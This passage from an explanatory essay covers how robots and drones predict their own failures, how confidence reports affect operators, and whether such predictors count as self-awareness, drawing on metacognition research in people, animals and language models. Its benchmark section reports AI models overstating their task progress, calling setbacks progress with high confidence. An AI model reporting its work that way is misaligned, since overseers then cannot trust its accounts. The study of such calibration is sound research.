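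In these experiments, however, the researchers chose the demonstrations by measuring uncertainty in possible starting scenes before the robot moved, not by waiting for it to stop during a task. The saving therefore comes from choosing good examples, and the experiments do not show how well the full cycle of stopping, asking and learning works in daily use. The uncertainty measured at the start may also be too low when a scene looks simple but is physically difficult.

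The press release also describes adapters, small additions to the network that store each new skill separately so that the robot does not forget old ones. These seem to come from *CLARE* (2026), a paper on continual learning.

A robot that asks for help at every step will rarely fail, but it won't save anyone work, so it also has to limit how often it asks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares three signals for deciding when to ask. A predictor trained to estimate the uncertainty of an action balanced success and requests for help better than either the entropy of the actions or the visual distance from earlier demonstrations.

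### Do self-assessments help operators?

If a robot doesn't request help, its supervisor has to notice when it is in trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to step in once per tunnel if it needed help. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour, including a point where the robot got stuck. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Where on the map people sent the robot when they stepped in also differed significantly with experience. Only five participants were experienced, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues conclude that robots should be able to request help and that people should still be able to step in without a request.

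Watching a robot work can also teach operators when to leave it alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions with real robots. Operators who had watched the robots work alone said they trusted them more and would be less likely to intervene. A robot's self-assessment might give an operator some of this knowledge before the first mission.

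In an experiment that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 online participants saw maps of the doughnut truck's deliveries and approved or cancelled each one. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling and much more if the gang caught the truck. Those who saw reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the truck's planning made significantly better decisions than the other groups.

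In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed had 155 participants guide a simulated robot past craters. The task ended if the robot fell into one. During the task, participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort. Each participant did some tasks with a confidence report and some without. For some participants the report came from the robot's simulations, and for others the researchers chose it at random.

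The payments created a cost rule like the drone's. A participant started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each step of manual driving. At the start, aborting was therefore better than letting the robot drive only if the robot's chance of failure was above 60%. Taking over for ten steps cost 1 point, so it was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points.

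Participants failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. The effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1) was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the robot's driving ability. Participants also aborted more often when they saw reports, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted tasks, not successes. The test treated the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

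Participants drove more of the way themselves when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported "good" or "very good". Their trust in the robot did not rise significantly with genuine reports. This doesn't necessarily count against the reports, since an accurate warning should make people rely on a robot less. Trust did rise, by at least one standard deviation, when the robot drove well.

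*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, a second online study by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), found better performance, better choices about when to rely on the robot, and more trust. These results are encouraging, but they come from simple simulated tasks in which participants risked only a small payment. A person supervising several real drones has less time to read each report and more to lose by misreading it. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a more realistic study, in which 21 people supervised a live robot while doing other work, but gives no results yet.

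### Needless stops and too much trust

A well-chosen threshold can still produce mostly needless stops. Of 100 flights that each have a 1% risk of crashing, 99 would on average have arrived safely. Stopping all 100 costs $2,000, the same as the one crash it prevents. That is acceptable on cost alone, but an operator who sees 99 needless stops for every useful one may begin to ignore the alarms or switch them off. This is called alarm fatigue, and the simple rule leaves out its cost.

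Some drone owners already switch off safety functions because they fear false alarms. In the forum thread *Does Ardupilot cut motor(s) when model crashes?*, one hobbyist plans to leave the crash check off in case a gust of wind triggers it. ArduPilot recommends disabling the check for unusual jobs, such as carrying a guide wire between mountain peaks, where the drone may tilt far from the intended angle without crashing. One way to reduce the burden on operators is to let the machine slow down by itself at a lower level of risk and alert a person only at a higher one.

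People may instead believe a confidence report too readily. In the crater study, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, even those the researchers had chosen at random. A robot that assesses itself poorly can therefore lead its operator to take over when it is doing well and leave it alone when it is about to fail.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend checking stated confidence against actual results, for example with the Brier score:

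Brier score = average of (stated probability of success − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time but always states 90%, its score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. If it always states 60%, its score is 0.24. The score measures the accuracy of the forecasts, not the robot's skill, so a robot that fails every task and states a 0% chance of success each time gets a perfect score of 0.

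## What human self-awareness has that a failure predictor lacks

A driver in fog might think, "I'm not sure I judged that gap correctly. I'm never good at this in fog, and last winter I nearly hit someone." Most people would call this self-awareness, a word that covers several capacities.

| Capacity | The driver in fog |
|---|---|
| Confidence in a single judgment | Doubts whether the gap was wide enough |
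| Beliefs about one's abilities in general | Knows that they drive badly in fog |
| Recognising a state as one's own | Knows that the doubt is theirs and not the passenger's |
| A self that persists through time | Remembers the near miss as something they did |
| Reporting and explaining doubts | Tells the passenger why they are slowing down |
| Conscious feeling | Feels uneasy |

A person can have some of these capacities without the others. Neuroscientist Stephen Fleming says in the Harvard Gazette's *It's not easy being your brain* that researchers have measured a basic form of metacognition in six-month-old infants, but that children under three or four are "notoriously bad" at knowing whether they know an answer. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists metacognition, a model of oneself and the world, and continuity over time as separate properties of artificial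 agents, and adds that measuring them does not establish consciousness. A drone could therefore have one of these capacities and lack the rest.

### Confidence in a single judgment

In a typical experiment on confidence, a person repeatedly makes the same kind of judgment, such as which of two boxes contains more dots, and rates their confidence each time. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains how to score the ratings. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is the same idea as a failure predictor's discrimination. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident.

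Suppose someone gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong. They report high confidence in 49 of the right answers (70%) and 9 of the wrong ones (30%). A randomly chosen right answer then has a 70% chance of having the higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is the ROC-AUC from earlier sections, applied to a person.

Sensitivity depends partly on skill. Someone who guesses every answer can't know which guesses were lucky, however good their introspection is. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend a measure that takes skill into account:

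metacognitive efficiency = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

Here *d*′ is a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how clearly a person can tell the two options apart. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind an answer when rating it, would need to match the person's sensitivity. A person with a *d*′ of 2 and no preference for either option is right about 84% of the time. If their meta-*d*′ is 1.4, their efficiency is 1.4/2, or 0.7, so their confidence ratings don't reflect about 30% of the evidence behind their answers.

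People do fairly well on this measure. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, found an efficiency of 0.80 in a group of 46 people who compared numbers of dots. Their average confidence was 0.80 after correct answers and 0.72 after errors.

People are worse at judging their performance in advance, as a failure predictor must, than afterwards. According to *Metacognition about the past and future*, people's forecasts of their own performance were much less well calibrated than their later judgments, and less sensitive to how well they did from one trial to the next. Someone who has been right 7 times out of 10 can sensibly forecast a 70% chance of success, but that forecast is the same for the trials they will get right and the ones they will get wrong. The forest drone's predictor has the image it is assessing, so its forecast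 can vary from one image to the next.

A machine and a person can also get the same ROC-AUC for different reasons. Fleming and Lau assume that every trial in an experiment is about equally hard, so that changes in accuracy and confidence come from noise inside the observer. But the images in a drone test range from clear views to blinding glare, so a predictor can score well by recognising hard images, without any information about how the vision software is processing them.

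### The substitution test

A researcher can test whether a predictor observes its own system's processing by replacing or switching off that system while keeping the predictor and its input the same. If the predictor's output doesn't change, it wasn't observing the system.

| Predictor | Input | Output after the base system is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Forest drone's predictor | Camera image | The same |
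| Variance score for the forest drone | The vision software's own estimate of its uncertainty | Different |
| *SAFE*, for robot arms | Activations of the network that controls the arm | Different |
| Stability monitor | Rotor speeds | Different |

The forest drone's predictor fails the test. If someone switched off the vision software in flight, the predictor would still give each image the same score.

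The predictor would also fail the kind of experiment psychologists use. Suppose the vision software varies slightly at random and maps the trees correctly in 80 of 100 attempts at the same image. The predictor gives that image the same score every time, so it separates the good maps from the bad ones no better than chance. A person who makes 100 equally hard judgments is usually somewhat more confident in the right ones.

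The predictor's knowledge of one program's weaknesses, learned in training, resembles the knowledge of one's own abilities that Flavell included in metacognition. But it can go out of date. If the program improves, the predictor may keep warning of failures that no longer happen.

Predictors that use a system's internal signals pass the test, but so does a car's oil-pressure light, which also responds if someone replaces or stops the engine. Passing shows that a device measures the system it is attached to, but human self-awareness involves much more.

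### One scale for different tasks

People can say whether they are surer of a colleague's name or of the way to the station, although the two judgments have little in common. *Does Confidence Use a Common Currency Across Two Visual Tasks?* (de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2014) tested how well people make such comparisons. Participants judged either the tilt of striped patches or how closely spaced the stripes were. After two judgments, they chose the one they were more confident about. They were as good at comparing a judgment of tilt with one of spacing as at comparing two judgments of tilt. If the brain kept confidence in a separate form for each task, they should have been worse at comparing across tasks.

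Two years later, de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016), in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, extended the test to hearing. Participants judged which way a striped patch had turned, or whether a second tone was higher or lower than the first. They made 400 comparisons each, without feedback, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 80% of the time. For each task, the researchers measured how precise people's judgments were (*P*) when they chose them as the more confident of the pair and when they did not:

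gain = (*P*chosen − *P*other) / average of the two

A gain of zero would mean that people's confidence had nothing to do with their precision.

| Judgment | Compared with one from the same task | Compared with one from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 62% | 71% |
| Hearing | 39% | 30% |

People judged their vision more accurately than their hearing, but comparing across the senses didn't make their judgments significantly less accurate. The data favoured no loss of accuracy over some loss by about four to one, which is moderate support from only 20 people.

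A drone with both the forest predictor and the stability monitor could not make this comparison, because a vision score of 0.5 was the forest drone's alarm level, while a rotor autocorrelation of about 0.5 is normal for a healthy drone. Neither number can be used for the other task, or for a third such as judging how long the battery will last.

Engineers can build a common scale by converting each score to a probability of crashing. A 3% risk from poor vision is then three times as serious as a 1% risk from a damaged propeller. But the engineers need recorded failures for each score, and they have to repeat the process for each new task. The participants in the hearing experiment needed only some practice at each task, and nobody calibrated their confidence.

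A common scale can also carry errors from one task to another. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* describes two tasks adjusted so that people got about 71% to 72% right in both. People's confidence in what they had seen still correlated closely with their confidence in what they remembered. So if someone trusts their eyesight less than equally accurate people do, they probably trust their memory less too.

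### From single judgments to beliefs about ability

A person's doubts about single judgments can build up into a belief about their ability. *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one answer affects how well they think the exam went, which in turn affects how good they think they are at studying.

Rouault and colleagues studied how this happens. In their first experiment, 29 people worked through blocks of 24 trials in which two dot-counting tasks appeared in random order. Each task was easy or hard, and gave feedback after every answer or not at all. At the end of each block, participants chose the task they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on their performance on that task.

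Participants got 85% right on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones, with or without feedback. When neither task gave feedback, they chose the easy one 28 percentage points more often than the hard one. When both did, the difference was 31 points. People can therefore judge their own ability reasonably well without feedback.

But participants also underrated themselves when they got no feedback. When only the hard task gave feedback, they chose it 28 points more often, even though they had done better on the easy one. They might simply have preferred to bet on a task they knew more about, but they also rated their performance lower on tasks without feedback.

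The third experiment tested whether these general beliefs come from confidence in single answers. Its 46 participants rated their confidence whenever they got no feedback. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one they would choose, and differences in accuracy and speed did not add significantly to the prediction. People with higher metacognitive efficiency were also better at picking out the easy task, although the correlation was modest (0.35).

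The forest drone's predictor does not combine its scores into an overall estimate of how well the drone flies in forests. If an engineer averaged a day's scores, any resulting belief about the drone's ability would be the engineer's. The stability monitor also keeps no lasting record of the drone's general condition.

The wheeled robot with the route map comes closer to human self-awareness. It combines individual forecasts into an estimate of its own performance on each route, though only for one task and one set of places.

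### Recognising a state as one's own

The stability monitor measures its own drone's rotors, but it has no representation of a self that they belong to. If it received another drone's rotor speeds by radio, it would calculate their autocorrelation in the same way. The researchers' analysis of recordings shows that the calculation doesn't even have to run on a drone.

Model-based fault detectors make a simple version of this distinction by separating movement that the drone's own motor commands explain from other movement. But the distinction applies only to movement. The software doesn't represent the rotors, camera and battery as parts of one thing that could crash.

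Psychologists' measures of confidence don't test for this capacity either. Researchers calculate metacognitive sensitivity only from confidence ratings and whether the answers were right, so they could calculate it the same way if one person rated another's answers. A high score for a machine is therefore no evidence that it recognises its states as its own.

People can mistake a choice they didn't make for their own, as experiments on "choice blindness" seem to show. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original study, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants did not point out 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified the choice with features that only the rejected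 face had.

More recent evidence suggests that people notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with a total of 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant mentioned them, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Some of the apparent blindness is therefore reluctance to speak up. But wider pupils show only that the brain responded to the swap, which can happen without awareness. The researchers also acknowledge that some comparisons involved few people.

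### A self that persists through time

The driver in fog connects today's doubt with a mistake last winter and an accident that might happen tonight, while the forest drone can't connect its present score even with the tree it passed a second ago. A digital twin stores details about one particular wing for years, longer than most people would remember them. But it is a record of an object, and the software that uses it does not treat the wing's past as its own.

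People's memory of their past selves is also unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to do so tended to move towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one, so a computer log would have been more accurate than their memory.

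Beyond an accurate record, a persisting self involves treating the person who made yesterday's mistake as the one who may suffer for it tomorrow. Rouault and colleagues' participants did this when they used their memory of past answers to choose how to earn a future bonus. The route-planning robot's past trips also affect its later ones, but its software doesn't represent the robot as the one that made them.

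### Explaining a doubt

The ground robot that stated its confidence in a sentence could not answer a follow-up question about the reason. *IVOA*'s predictor could label a likely error, but the researchers had to work out the cause.

People can nearly always give a reason, though it may be wrong. In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, passers-by judged the quality of several articles of clothing. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people strongly favoured the article on the far right, but none mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly about position, almost everyone denied that it had affected them.

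Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often don't observe the processes behind their choices. Instead, people report a plausible cause, such as better fabric, and are right when it happens to be the real one. If so, many human explanations fail a version of the substitution test, because an onlooker with the same ideas about why people like clothes could give the same explanation. The forest drone's predictor is similar, since it estimates from outside which images usually cause trouble.

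Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how far this conclusion extends. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the clothing study are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. A person may know that they prefer one pair of stockings without knowing what caused the preference. Similarly, the driver can be right to feel unsure but wrong about the reason. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence gives good reason to distrust people's explanations, but it counts much less against their confidence ratings, which the dot experiments tested against right and wrong answers.

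### Feeling unsure

A failure predictor's accuracy does not show whether the machine feels anything, because even in people, accurate confidence and conscious experience can each occur without the other. Fleming and Lau describe patients with a form of blindsight who have a hunch that something is in front of them but report no experience of seeing it. Their hunches can make their confidence more accurate than chance. A person having a vivid hallucination may be very confident and completely wrong, but is still having a conscious experience.

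The experiments don't support the headline about teaching drones to "feel pain", because none of them tested for a feeling. Some theories of consciousness give self-monitoring a role, but they require more than an accurate warning of failure.

### Does a broader system close the gap?

Many of the limits above come from narrowness. A general-purpose model can attempt many tasks, rate its confidence on one scale for all of them, remember what it did and explain its doubts in words. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models judge their own progress. Their benchmark contains 41,321 task instances in simulated homes, from waving a hand to finding bread, eating it and then lying down. They ran eight models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, on the same 100 tasks.

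Before each action, a model received an image from its own viewpoint, a list of the objects in view and a record of its actions so far. It then reported which parts of the task were complete and whether its last action had helped, and predicted which parts it would complete by the end, with a confidence for each answer. The simulator checked the answers. In about half of the runs, it also interfered at least once, for example by making the model drop what it was holding. The models received no error message when this happened and had to detect it themselves.

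| Judgment | Calibration error | Calibration error after correction | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | 14–55% | 7–13% | 72–87% |
| What is complete now | 5–23% | 4–9% | 63–93% |
| Whether the last action helped | 6–30% | 0–7% | 53–83% |
| Forecast during the task | 9–45% | 4–8% | 72–81% |
| What was complete at the end | 9–35% | 9–14% | 69–86% |

The ranges cover the eight models. Every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance on every kind of judgment, across a wide variety of tasks. No drone predictor in the earlier sections covers such a variety of judgments and tasks. All eight models were also worse calibrated before a task than after it, as people are.

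But the models were generally overconfident. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, and the average confidence of all eight was higher than their accuracy. Gemini's confidence in its progress stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout. A simple correction greatly reduced the calibration errors, but the researchers had to fit it separately for each model and each kind of judgment, using the correct answers.

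The models were good at recognising real progress but often missed setbacks, reporting them as no change or even as progress. In one run, the simulator made a model drop a piece of bread. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and its hunger level had not changed. In another, DeepSeek correctly reported progress after picking up a mop, then reported no change when the mop fell, each time with 99% confidence. Models also counted useless actions as progress. During a task that required bread, one ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence.

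When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the forecast became 27.3 percentage points less accurate on average. Forecasts improved overall when models revised them, but models made revisions in only 12.5% of steps and usually kept predicting complete success.

Yang and colleagues tested the models only in simulation and with one image per step, so they might do better with video. More fundamentally, the benchmark doesn't include a substitution test. Each model judged its progress from images and written records, and a different model might have judged it just as well from the same records. Good results would therefore show that a model can follow events in a kitchen, but not that it can observe its own processing.

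Two reviews of language models report mixed evidence on that question. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that found behaviour resembling metacognition and others that found the models far from able to give effective confidence judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that self-knowledge in these models is detectable but limited. It describes an experiment much like a substitution test, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information that an outside observer didn't have. In another study, however, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The evidence for control is weaker still. According to van Duijn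 and colleagues, language models often have signals of their own uncertainty but don't use them to change what they do.

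## Whether failure prediction is a minimal form of self-awareness

Failure predictors lack most of the self-awareness that the driver in fog has, but they might still have the simplest part of it. Some flatworms have eyes that do little more than tell light from dark, and biologists still call them eyes. Whether failure prediction similarly counts as self-awareness depends on what the simplest form of self-awareness is. Researchers have proposed several definitions that are precise enough to test on a drone.

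### Criteria based on function

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) argues that the word "consciousness" covers two different kinds of computation. The first, C1, is global availability, which means that a person can recall a piece of information, act on it and talk about it. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, in which a system monitors its own processing and obtains information about itself. Examples of C2 include feeling confident, noticing one's own mistake and knowing the position of one's body. C2 can occur without C1. For example, typists slow down after a wrong keystroke even when they haven't consciously noticed it.

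Self-monitoring is the strongest basis for calling these drones minimally self-aware. According to Dehaene and colleagues, most machine-learning systems have no self-monitoring, but exceptions include a design in which a second network learns to predict the performance of the first. The forest drone's predictor closely fits this description. The stability monitor also qualifies if self-monitoring is interpreted generously, since rotor speeds are information about the drone's own body.

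Both systems fit the fuller description less well. A self-monitoring machine would keep a list of its subprograms, estimate how likely each is to succeed at various tasks, and constantly update those estimates, for example when a part fails. The forest predictor covers only one subprogram and one task, and its scores would stay the same if that subprogram broke. The stability monitor might respond to a broken part, but it doesn't estimate how likely any subprogram is to succeed.

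Neither has C1. Dehaene and colleagues give a car's low-fuel light as an example of a signal without it. When the light comes on, the engine burns fuel as before, and the car does not head for a petrol station even if its GPS map shows one. Unlike the light, the forest drone's alarm changes what the machine does, but only by starting a set of fixed manoeuvres. The drone cannot use a morning of poor scores to choose a less wooded route home.

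*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. It assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers dispute. The indicator closest to failure prediction is "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise".

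Activity in the brain's visual areas can come from the outside world, memory, imagination or random noise. One theory holds that an automatic mechanism sorts these sources, and that a perception becomes conscious when the mechanism marks it as reliable. Having such a mechanism is therefore a proposed indicator of consciousness. Supporters of the theory cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham in which people identified shapes equally well under two conditions but reported seeing them less often in one. A related indicator requires the marks to go to a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to accept whatever is marked as reliable. This would explain why the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

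Butlin and colleagues sketch how engineers could build such a monitor. A second network would take the activations of one layer of a perception network and output the probability that the layer's representation is correct. To train it, engineers could check one sense against another. Daftry and colleagues did something very similar when they used a stereo camera to check the maps made from a single camera's images. But their predictor does not meet the indicator, because it cannot tell a good map from a bad one made from the same image.

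The variance score, which the forest drone's vision software calculates from its own estimates, fits the indicator better but was worse at predicting errors, so a score that more closely resembles metacognition is not necessarily more useful. The stability monitor doesn't deal with perceptions, and neither drone has a general system for forming beliefs.

Even meeting one indicator would not prove much. Butlin and colleagues think some indicators barely raise the probability of consciousness on their own, and *Sentient AI in robots and agents* advises against treating any single indicator as sufficient. The list in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also sets a stricter standard for metacognition, which must "monitor, model and understand, and control" lower-level processes. The forest predictor cannot control the vision software. It can only trigger a movement that may give the software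 a better picture.

Engineers who work on *computational self-awareness* use a less demanding standard. They commonly grade a system by what it has information about, using a scheme adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's kinds of self-knowledge.

| Level | What the system has information about |
|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | Events that affect it |
| Interaction awareness | How its actions and its surroundings affect each other |
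| Time awareness | The past and the likely future |
| Goal awareness | Its own aims and limits |
| Meta-self-awareness | Its own awareness and how well it works |

The follow-up to the stability monitor forecasts a loss of control from recent measurements, so it has a little time awareness. The forest predictor estimates how well the drone is perceiving, so an engineer could even say that it partly reaches the top level. But a thermostat arguably reaches the bottom level. Engineers can use the scheme to compare designs, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the machine represents the machine itself.

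### Monitoring without representing

Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that a metacognitive process has to be about another mental process, not merely higher in a hierarchy. Their example is the brain system that scans unattended sights and sounds for anything relevant. It monitors perceptions, but it deals with the things perceived, such as a shout, rather than the fact that the person is hearing one.

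To meet this requirement, a drone would not need a theory of minds, but some state inside it would have to be about its own processing. Carruthers and Williams accept that a creature could represent its own thoughts without having any concept of a thought. In the same way, someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" can be thinking about a bear without knowing that it is one.

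The forest predictor's score could be about either the scene or the vision software. Daftry and colleagues seem to think it is about the software, since they describe introspection as relying on "a learned performance model of its internal algorithm". They have a point, because the same training with different vision software would produce different scores for the same picture.

The forest predictor's score is like a map of dangerous bends based on one driver's accidents. The map contains information about her driving, and another driver's map would look different, but it is still a map of bends. It doesn't distinguish a slippery bend from one where she brakes too late, and she can use it without knowing which is which. Similarly, everything the drone does with its score can be explained by reading the score as "this scene is hard".

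Reading a system's internal signals is not enough to establish even minimal self-awareness. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, point out that each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it, so if a representation of a representation were enough for metacognition, nearly every network would have it. They also doubt that an ordinary confidence score counts as metacognition, because it is so easy to compute.

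Kanai and colleagues propose that a meta-representation should represent the process that turns an input into a perception. To show that this is possible, they trained 600 small networks on each of several sets of images or sounds. They then gave a larger network only the connection strengths of these networks, 4,096 numbers each. It learned to compress them in a way that separated the visual networks from the auditory ones. This comes much closer to representing a process than a failure score does. But the larger network represents other networks, not itself, and Kanai and colleagues leave open whether brains contain anything similar.

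### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar problem in animals. In Scientific American, Fleming describes how the psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to press one lever for a low sound and another for a high one. Natua got a fish for each correct answer. A third lever gave him an easier trial, and he learned to press it only when the sounds were hard to tell apart. The longer he wavered between the first two levers, the more likely he was to choose the third. Smith concluded that Natua recognised that he did not know the answer.

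Macaques behave similarly. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges whether a pattern is dense or sparse, and gets a reward for a right answer or a time-out for a wrong one. It can also decline the trial and move straight to the next. Most macaques decline more often as the patterns get harder to judge.

Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys are only weighing their options. An uncertain monkey expects neither answer to be rewarded, so declining to answer looks better. Its uncertainty affects the choice, but the monkey need not be aware of being uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* explains that the psychologist Josef Perner regards this difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it as the biggest obstacle to detecting metacognition from behaviour.

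To illustrate how much weighing options can achieve, suppose a reward is worth 1, a time-out is worth −0.5 and declining is always worth 0. These values are invented.

guessing between two answers: 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25

guessing among six answers: 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.5 = −0.25

A monkey that has no idea of the answer should guess when there are two possible answers and decline when there are six. Capuchin monkeys do roughly this. In the original task, which had two answers, they did not use the option to decline sensibly, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. When a later experiment offered six answers, they began to decline hard trials. Carruthers had suggested before that experiment that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk.

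Carruthers and Williams also cite a 2019 experiment they both worked on, in which autistic and non-autistic adults did two tasks. One was modelled on the monkeys' task, and in the other, participants reported their confidence in words. If both tasks relied on the same awareness of uncertainty, people who did well on one should have done well on the other, but the correlation was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic participants were as good as the others at declining trials but worse at reporting their confidence.

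The result supports Carruthers and Williams, although a correlation near zero can also arise when a task measures ability unreliably. They admit that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, one for each task. But then the monkeys' ability would no longer look like a first step towards the human one. That link mattered a great deal to Smith's group. Their paper *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) agreed with Carruthers that metacognition in animals unable to read other minds would be dramatic evidence that metacognition came before mindreading.

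For the drones, the first-order reading fits much better. A delivery drone that weighs the risk of a crash against the drawbacks of stopping makes the same kind of calculation as the monkey in the example. The forest drone does even less, because it compares its score with a fixed threshold and doesn't weigh any outcomes. The argument about monkeys is hard to settle because researchers have to infer a monkey's reasoning from its behaviour. Engineers wrote the forest drone's software, so they know that no further step comes between the score and the manoeuvre.

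### Metacognition without a concept of mind

Some positions fall between those of Smith and Carruthers. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defends *procedural* metacognition, in which an animal monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without representing its mental states as mental states. She defines cognitive activity as activity with an informational goal, such as trying to remember something or to tell two sounds apart.

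According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, researchers generally also require the cue behind the behaviour to be private, meaning it comes from inside the animal. How dense a pattern looks is not a private cue, because an onlooker could use it just as well. These two requirements divide the drones' monitors quite sharply.

| Monitor | Does the activity have an informational goal? | Is the cue private? |
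|---|---|---|
| Forest predictor | Yes, mapping the trees | No, it is the camera image |
| Variance score | Yes, mapping the trees | Yes, it comes from the vision software |
| Stability monitor | No, the goal is to keep the drone steady | Yes, it comes from the rotors |
| Detector of hesitation in the PX4 autopilot | Partly, since the software is looking for a route | Only partly, since an onlooker can see the drone turning |

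The last row has a parallel in animals. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* discusses how researchers should treat wavering like Natua's, since the animal can feel its own movement and others can see it.

Neither of the two main drone monitors counts as procedural metacognition by this standard. The forest drone could qualify if its variance score triggered the sideways manoeuvre, because it would then monitor its search for distances with a signal from inside that search and act to improve the search. Daftry and colleagues tested that score only on recorded images.

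Researchers who doubted that monkeys have metacognition have since accepted a minimal form of it, which they call *model-free*. An animal has it if it represents one of its own states or processes without having even a simple model of its mind. In their two examples, curiosity and failed memory searches involve a signal that amounts to "unknown", and decisions about mental effort rely on a signal for how hard the brain is already working.

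The closest thing to an "unknown" signal on a drone is the disagreement among the networks on Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor. But their formula merges this disagreement with the predicted danger, so the planner slows the quadrotor for both known hazards and gaps in the training, without distinguishing between them. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues that great apes, by contrast, sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack a particular piece of information, and then look for it.

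On current evidence, the forest predictor makes first-order assessments of scenes, and the stability monitor measures the drone's physical condition. Monitors that use disagreement or variance are better candidates for the minimal kinds of metacognition, but still weak ones as long as the rest of the system handles their output like any other hazard signal.

### "Self-aware", "self-reflective" and in pain

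The researchers often describe their work in terms that suggest more than this. Daftry and colleagues define introspection in a footnote as "the act or process of self-awareness", and in their conclusion they recommend an introspective check for every perception system "in order to be self-aware". They also write that introspection allows "end-to-end observation of the robot's computational activity". The predictor they built observes none of that activity during a flight, which lets it raise an alarm early but means it lacks the self-observation that would justify calling it introspection.

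The Delft project on damaged drones began in 2020 with the promise of "physical self-awareness". Its leader, Coen de Visser, told DroneXL that a robot with the planned algorithm, 4SENCE, "effectively becomes aware of its physical limitations" and can decide whether to land or finish its job. The autocorrelation that the team later measured does not provide knowledge of those limitations.

The headline about drones that "feel pain" has some merit as a description of function. The Delft indicator gives a warning and a rough location but no cause, like the sore ankle the researchers compare it to.

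Technische Universität München put "self-reflective" in quotation marks when it announced its robot arm. The underlying measure appears to be how much two copies of a network disagree. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's stricter use of "reflective", in which reflective processes monitor how a decision is being made and find out what is going wrong. The robot, by contrast, stops and waits for a person to work out what it needs to learn.

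The word "metacognition" has also become a design slogan. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, argue that AI systems should monitor themselves and decide how much computation each problem deserves. Monitoring alone does not satisfy them. They want a controller that lowers the total of

average (loss + α × running cost) + β × overhead of the controller

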